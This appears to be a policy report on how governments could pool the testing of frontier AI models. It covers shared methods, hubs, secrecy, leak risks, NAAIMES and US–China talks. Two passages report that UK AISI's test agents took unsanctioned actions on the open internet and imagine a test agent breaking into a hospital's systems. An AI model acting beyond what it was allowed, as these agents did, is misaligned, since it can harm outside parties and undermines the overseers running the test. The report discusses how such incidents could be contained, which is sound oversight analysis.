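Some flaws are also harder to find than others. If half the flaws are easy, with a 0.7 probability that a given team finds each one, and half are hard, with a 0.1 probability, the average is still 0.4. Three independent teams would together find 97 per cent of the easy flaws but only 27 per cent of the hard ones, or 62 per cent overall.

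By this calculation, one institute with three teams that worked differently would do just as well as teams from different countries. Foreign teams are worth having if they think differently, which seems likely when one consists of former signals-intelligence staff and another of university researchers.

The easiest way for governments to pool their testing is to agree on common methods, but the more closely their teams follow those methods, the more likely they are to miss the same flaws.

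Common methods help a great deal, though, when the aim is to measure something rather than search for it. The Active Site trial, for example, estimated only that models multiply novices' success rate in the laboratory by somewhere between 0.74 and 2.62. If five countries each ran the same trial and got a similar estimate, combining their results would narrow the interval by a factor of √5, to roughly 1.05 to 1.85. That would be fairly good evidence that the models helped. The countries could combine their results only if they all used the same tasks and scoring.

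### Sixty agreements or sixteen

Companies could benefit from pooling too, because it would spare them repeated demands. If six developers each made a separate arrangement with each of ten national institutes, there would be 60 arrangements. If each developer and institute dealt only with a single hub, there would be 16. An eleventh institute would add six arrangements without the hub and one with it.

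Each arrangement can take considerable work. OpenAI met UK AISI about once a week in the summer of 2025. If ten institutes wanted the same attention, OpenAI would have about two meetings every working day.

But no developer faces ten such institutes today. If all six developers dealt only with CAISI and UK AISI, they would have 12 arrangements, fewer than the hub would need to serve ten countries. A hub would therefore mostly save companies from demands they can still refuse. Companies would find it much more attractive if many governments made testing compulsory.

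Relying on a hub is also risky, because a pause in its testing affects every country that depends on it. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months after its agents took unsanctioned actions on the open internet in July 2026. It had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If UK AISI had been the only tester for ten countries, none of them would have had such tests during the pause.

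A company could also refuse to give the hub access to its models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. By December, UK AISI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so any refusal by OpenAI did not last long.

### What countries would have to reveal

Pooling can take several forms, some of which risk exposing secrets. Governments could agree on how to run a sound test without sharing classified information, but they would struggle to check each other's models for such information without revealing what to look for.

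| Form of pooling | What each country reveals | What it takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared methods | How it tests in general, but no questions or answers | Very little |
| Shared results | What a model did, with some hint of what the test covered | That the other country tested well |
| Joint tests | Its tasks and scoring rules, and often its mistakes | That its partners can keep a secret |
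| Divided specialisms | A verdict in its own field and little else | Every verdict outside that field |
| A single international body | Whatever the body needs, to staff from many countries | The body's judgement and security |

Dividing the specialisms between countries would protect secrets well. Britain might test for cyber attacks, Japan for chemical weapons and the United States for nuclear ones. But only one team would then look for each kind of danger, so pooling would no longer let one team catch flaws that another misses.

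AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a compromise proposed by Canada's AI safety institute. Evaluators would state clearly what a test was for and how they ran it, but withhold weapons and cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks. A partner could then judge whether the test was sensible, but not whether the answer key was right.

### What countries have done together so far

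CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Both models are now far behind the best. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay by Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), says the institutes worked under a memorandum of understanding and had begun testing models from three leading companies. It calls this a "constructive learning experience for both sides".

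Either institute could have tested the two models alone, but working together let each compare its results with another government's. When two teams get different scores from the same model on similar tasks, at least one may have failed to draw out the model's full ability or marked its answers wrongly. A team working alone might never notice such a mistake. The institutes went on to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 and Kimi K3 in 2026.

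The international network that ran the ten-language exercise is broader but shares less sensitive work. Zelikow and colleagues write that ten countries and the European Union agreed to create it at the Seoul summit in 2024. It began that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the EU and nine countries as members: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

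After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members changed the network's name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. They dropped the word "safety", concentrated on the science of measurement, and made Britain the coordinator. In the announcement, the British AI minister spoke of trust and progress and did not mention weapons.

In July 2026, the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance explains how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's ability, keep useful records and make results comparable. The network wrote it mainly for private evaluators and planned to address AI agents next.

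The guidance took 20 months to appear, and one country could have written most of it, since NIST's draft on automated tests had already covered much of the same material. The network added agreement among ten members, which makes their results easier to compare. Its ten-language exercise, by contrast, would have been hard for one country to run alone, because the institutes needed fluent speakers of every language to check the grades.

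Britain has also used foreign expertise without a formal network. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a practice computer network with much stronger defences than its earlier ones. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

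UK AISI took five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy range, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time the institute used the range. Countries therefore have good reason to share the work of building ranges. If five countries each took five months to build a range and staggered their starts by a month, a new one could be ready every month.

Zero Energy also shows that having more reviewers does not ensure that every mistake is caught. Three organisations had worked on the range, but a router's settings were still wrong when the models ran. The mistake let a model reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

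In April 2026, OpenAI began briefing members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that the aim was to get them vetted for access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for people who defend computer networks. OpenAI vetted American government applicants the same way it vetted commercial customers.

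These briefings were not joint testing. They could give New Zealand, which isn't in NAAIMES, access to a model that no company there makes, but OpenAI could have offered each government the same access separately. Nothing in the Axios account suggests that the five governments compared findings.

### Two plans for something bigger

Zelikow and colleagues propose a "coalition security enterprise". Its members would assess threats, develop countermeasures, prepare their societies for attacks, and deal with uncertainty about where the technology is going. Zelikow's co-authors include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

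Under the plan, each government gives one or more institutions the lead on the most sensitive tests. These institutions work inside and outside the AI companies and protect the companies' intellectual property. They can also use data that only governments have, such as police information. A small "Coalition for AI Defense" forms the inner circle. Around it are the countries and companies that supply AI technology, then the wider group of safety institutes, and then the rest of the world.

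Zelikow and colleagues want the enterprise to check commercial products and also to study weapons that a hostile state might develop with AI systems unlike anything private companies are building. This is a strong reason for close allies to pool intelligence, since no company can provide a model that a foreign army has built in secret.

The plan reserves the work for countries that are "ready, willing, and able". This protects secrets and discourages free riders, but it excludes many countries that need help and several that know languages and armed groups the participating countries don't.

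*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions, which together would include more countries and have more power. Governments would first regulate the training and release of frontier models at home. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors civilian nuclear material. The new agency would grow out of the institutes' tests and network, and could eventually inspect data centres.

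A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries an incentive to join, because they could not import the most advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified their regimes. Finally, the United States and its allies could train frontier models together in a public-private project.

Belfield's case depends on the largest models continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. A few huge data centres are easier to watch than thousands of small ones, and many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies. Belfield accepts that the proposals would be much less compelling if this changed.

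The comparison with the IAEA works better for counting chips than for testing models. An inspector can check whether a country's uranium is all there without knowing how to build a bomb. An AI agency could count chips in the same way, but to judge whether a model can help with a weapon, it would need the tests and some of the secrets behind them. It could still check whether a national institute had tested a model, how long the work took and which version it tested. This information would be useful, and a country could reveal it fairly safely.

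The joint project would create a new conflict of interest, because governments would be testing a model they had spent billions on. They might be as reluctant as any company to hear bad news before the launch.

### Secrets, costs and American control

An intelligence service that receives information from a foreign partner normally needs that partner's permission to pass it on. If an American threat model included a tip from France, CAISI would normally need France's permission before sharing it with Canada. If the threat model drew on intelligence from several countries, one refusal could hold up the whole document. Governments can often avoid this problem by sharing a conclusion instead of the report behind it. For example, they could ask a partner to test whether a model can help with a particular stage of the threat model, without revealing the source of the concern.

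Nuclear secrets are harder to share. American law allows officials to give Restricted Data to another country only under a formal agreement, and Britain has had one since 1958. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids its nuclear-weapon states to help other countries make nuclear weapons. Only three members of NAAIMES have such weapons, so the network could not lawfully circulate a full answer key on bomb design. But a member without them, such as Kenya, only needs to know whether the model is dangerous, and perhaps what the warning signs are. The NNSA has already shared warning signs with a private company.

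Pooling makes both discoveries and leaks more likely because more institutes are involved. Suppose each institute that holds a company's unreleased safeguards has a 2 per cent chance of leaking them in a year. With two institutes, the chance of at least one leak is about 4 per cent, and with ten it is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰). One solution is to keep the model in one place and let visiting testers use it there. Another is for an institute to tell its partners about a flaw only after the company has repaired it.

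Tests can also leak. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, developed with CAISI. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's policy head, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn widely distributed ones. Questions shared with ten institutes instead of two have more ways to end up in a model's training data.

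Companies may also worry about what a foreign regulator would do with the results. The European Commission can fine a developer or order a recall, so a developer might stop giving CAISI voluntary access if the findings could reach the Commission. Governments could agree beforehand which findings they may use for enforcement, although the Commission could hardly promise to ignore a serious danger.

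Free riding could leave everyone with too little testing. If a programme cost $50 million a year and were worth $20 million to each of ten countries, it would be worth $200 million in total, but no country would gain by paying for it alone, and each would have an incentive to let the others pay. But countries can contribute things other than money. Kenya, for example, could supply people to grade answers in Kiswahili and in return see the results in every language. Contributors could also get results earlier than everyone else.

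Allies compete with each other too. An American company might suspect French testers of favouring Mistral, a French developer, and could reasonably insist that testers have no ties to its competitors.

American control is the hardest problem to work around, because most of the leading closed models come from American companies. The US government showed the extent of this control in June 2026, when its export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable offline and its officials stopped CAISI from publishing assessments. The United States also has its own aims in the network. In February, CAISI said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there, and that the emerging consensus on methods reflected many of its own efforts.

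The statement is less sinister than it may sound, because every member of an international body advocates for its own interests. But the other members have little leverage if Washington withdraws. Britain has the most, because its testing institute is bigger than the American one and companies have found its reports useful. Other countries could gain some by becoming the best at one thing. All of them can test open-weight models without permission, which preserves some independence as long as those models stay only a few months behind the frontier.

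### Could China take part?

A testing pool without China leaves out a country that develops some of the best open-weight models, which many other countries use. China did not sign the 2024 agreement to create the network, though Zelikow and colleagues thought it planned to set up its own institute.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The American text uses the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promises another exchange "by November", while the Chinese text keeps the word "AI" and says "in November". Neither passage mentions testing models.

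Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on 10 November, saying he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Xi called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

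Bessent's main AI announcement afterwards concerned military decisions. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in those that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included even this agreement. There is no public sign so far that the two countries have exchanged methods for testing models.

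Rivalry limits what the United States and China could exchange. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said people were using them in cyber attacks, and the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions in the week of the summit. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times reports in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Trump was open to joint safeguards but also said, "Whoever wins SI wins." He acknowledged that China would develop its own chips if the United States refused to sell them, which would weaken the incentive in Belfield's chips agreement.

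Neither country will show the other how it tests for cyber attacks, because the tests would reveal which attacks it can detect. The two countries would also struggle to agree on which answers to political questions should count as correct, as the dispute over DeepSeek showed.

The United States and China could still share rules for running tests safely. If an American test agent misbehaved online, as UK AISI's agents did in July, and got into a hospital's computers in Shanghai, Chinese officials might reasonably take it for an attack by the American government. A quick call through the incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and the American side could explain what had happened without revealing the test's purpose. They could also exchange advice on limiting an agent's internet access, much of which UK AISI has already published.

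The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he will put AI at the top of the agenda and hopes for a global agreement, according to The Jakarta Post. But Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit, so an agreement on incidents and methods has a much better chance than one that creates an international inspector.

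### Which pooling suits which threat

Countries can pool testing most freely where the knowledge involved is least secret, and they gain most where their knowledge differs. Language testing suits pooling because it requires little secret knowledge and countries have expertise in different languages. Weapons design is harder to pool because the knowledge is so secret, and the United States would also gain less from pooling it.

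| Threat | What countries can pool | What they should keep to themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Verdicts and warning signs; fuller tests between the United States and Britain | Designs and answer keys |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Trials with harmless materials, using the same tasks and scoring | Weapons records and intelligence on particular groups |
| Cyber attacks | The cost of building ranges, and results on each model | How their own networks detect intruders |
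| Weak safeguards | Separate searches by different methods, with a joint list afterwards | Flaws that the company has not yet repaired |
| Extremism and influence operations | Joint tests with local speakers in many countries | Sources, and code words that are still in use |
| Agents that act outside a test | Incident alerts and safety rules, including with China | The purpose and content of the test |

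Most countries will have to trust someone else's assessment of whether an AI model poses a nuclear weapons risk. An assessment is easier to trust if they ask how long the test took and which version of the model the testers had. The answers wouldn't reveal anything about nuclear weapons.

Chemical and biological testing would benefit most from a common method, because individual trials have been too small to support many firm conclusions. A government with records from past weapons programs could help choose the test tasks without explaining its choices to every partner.

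Teams looking for jailbreaks should work separately before they compare lists. CAISI and UK AISI could do this immediately with any company that invites both. The company would have to duplicate some effort, but the teams could use the overlap between their lists to estimate roughly how many weaknesses neither had found.

A single international body isn't yet a good way to test for any of these threats. It could not hold the most important secrets, and the companies and governments it would depend on could cut off its access.
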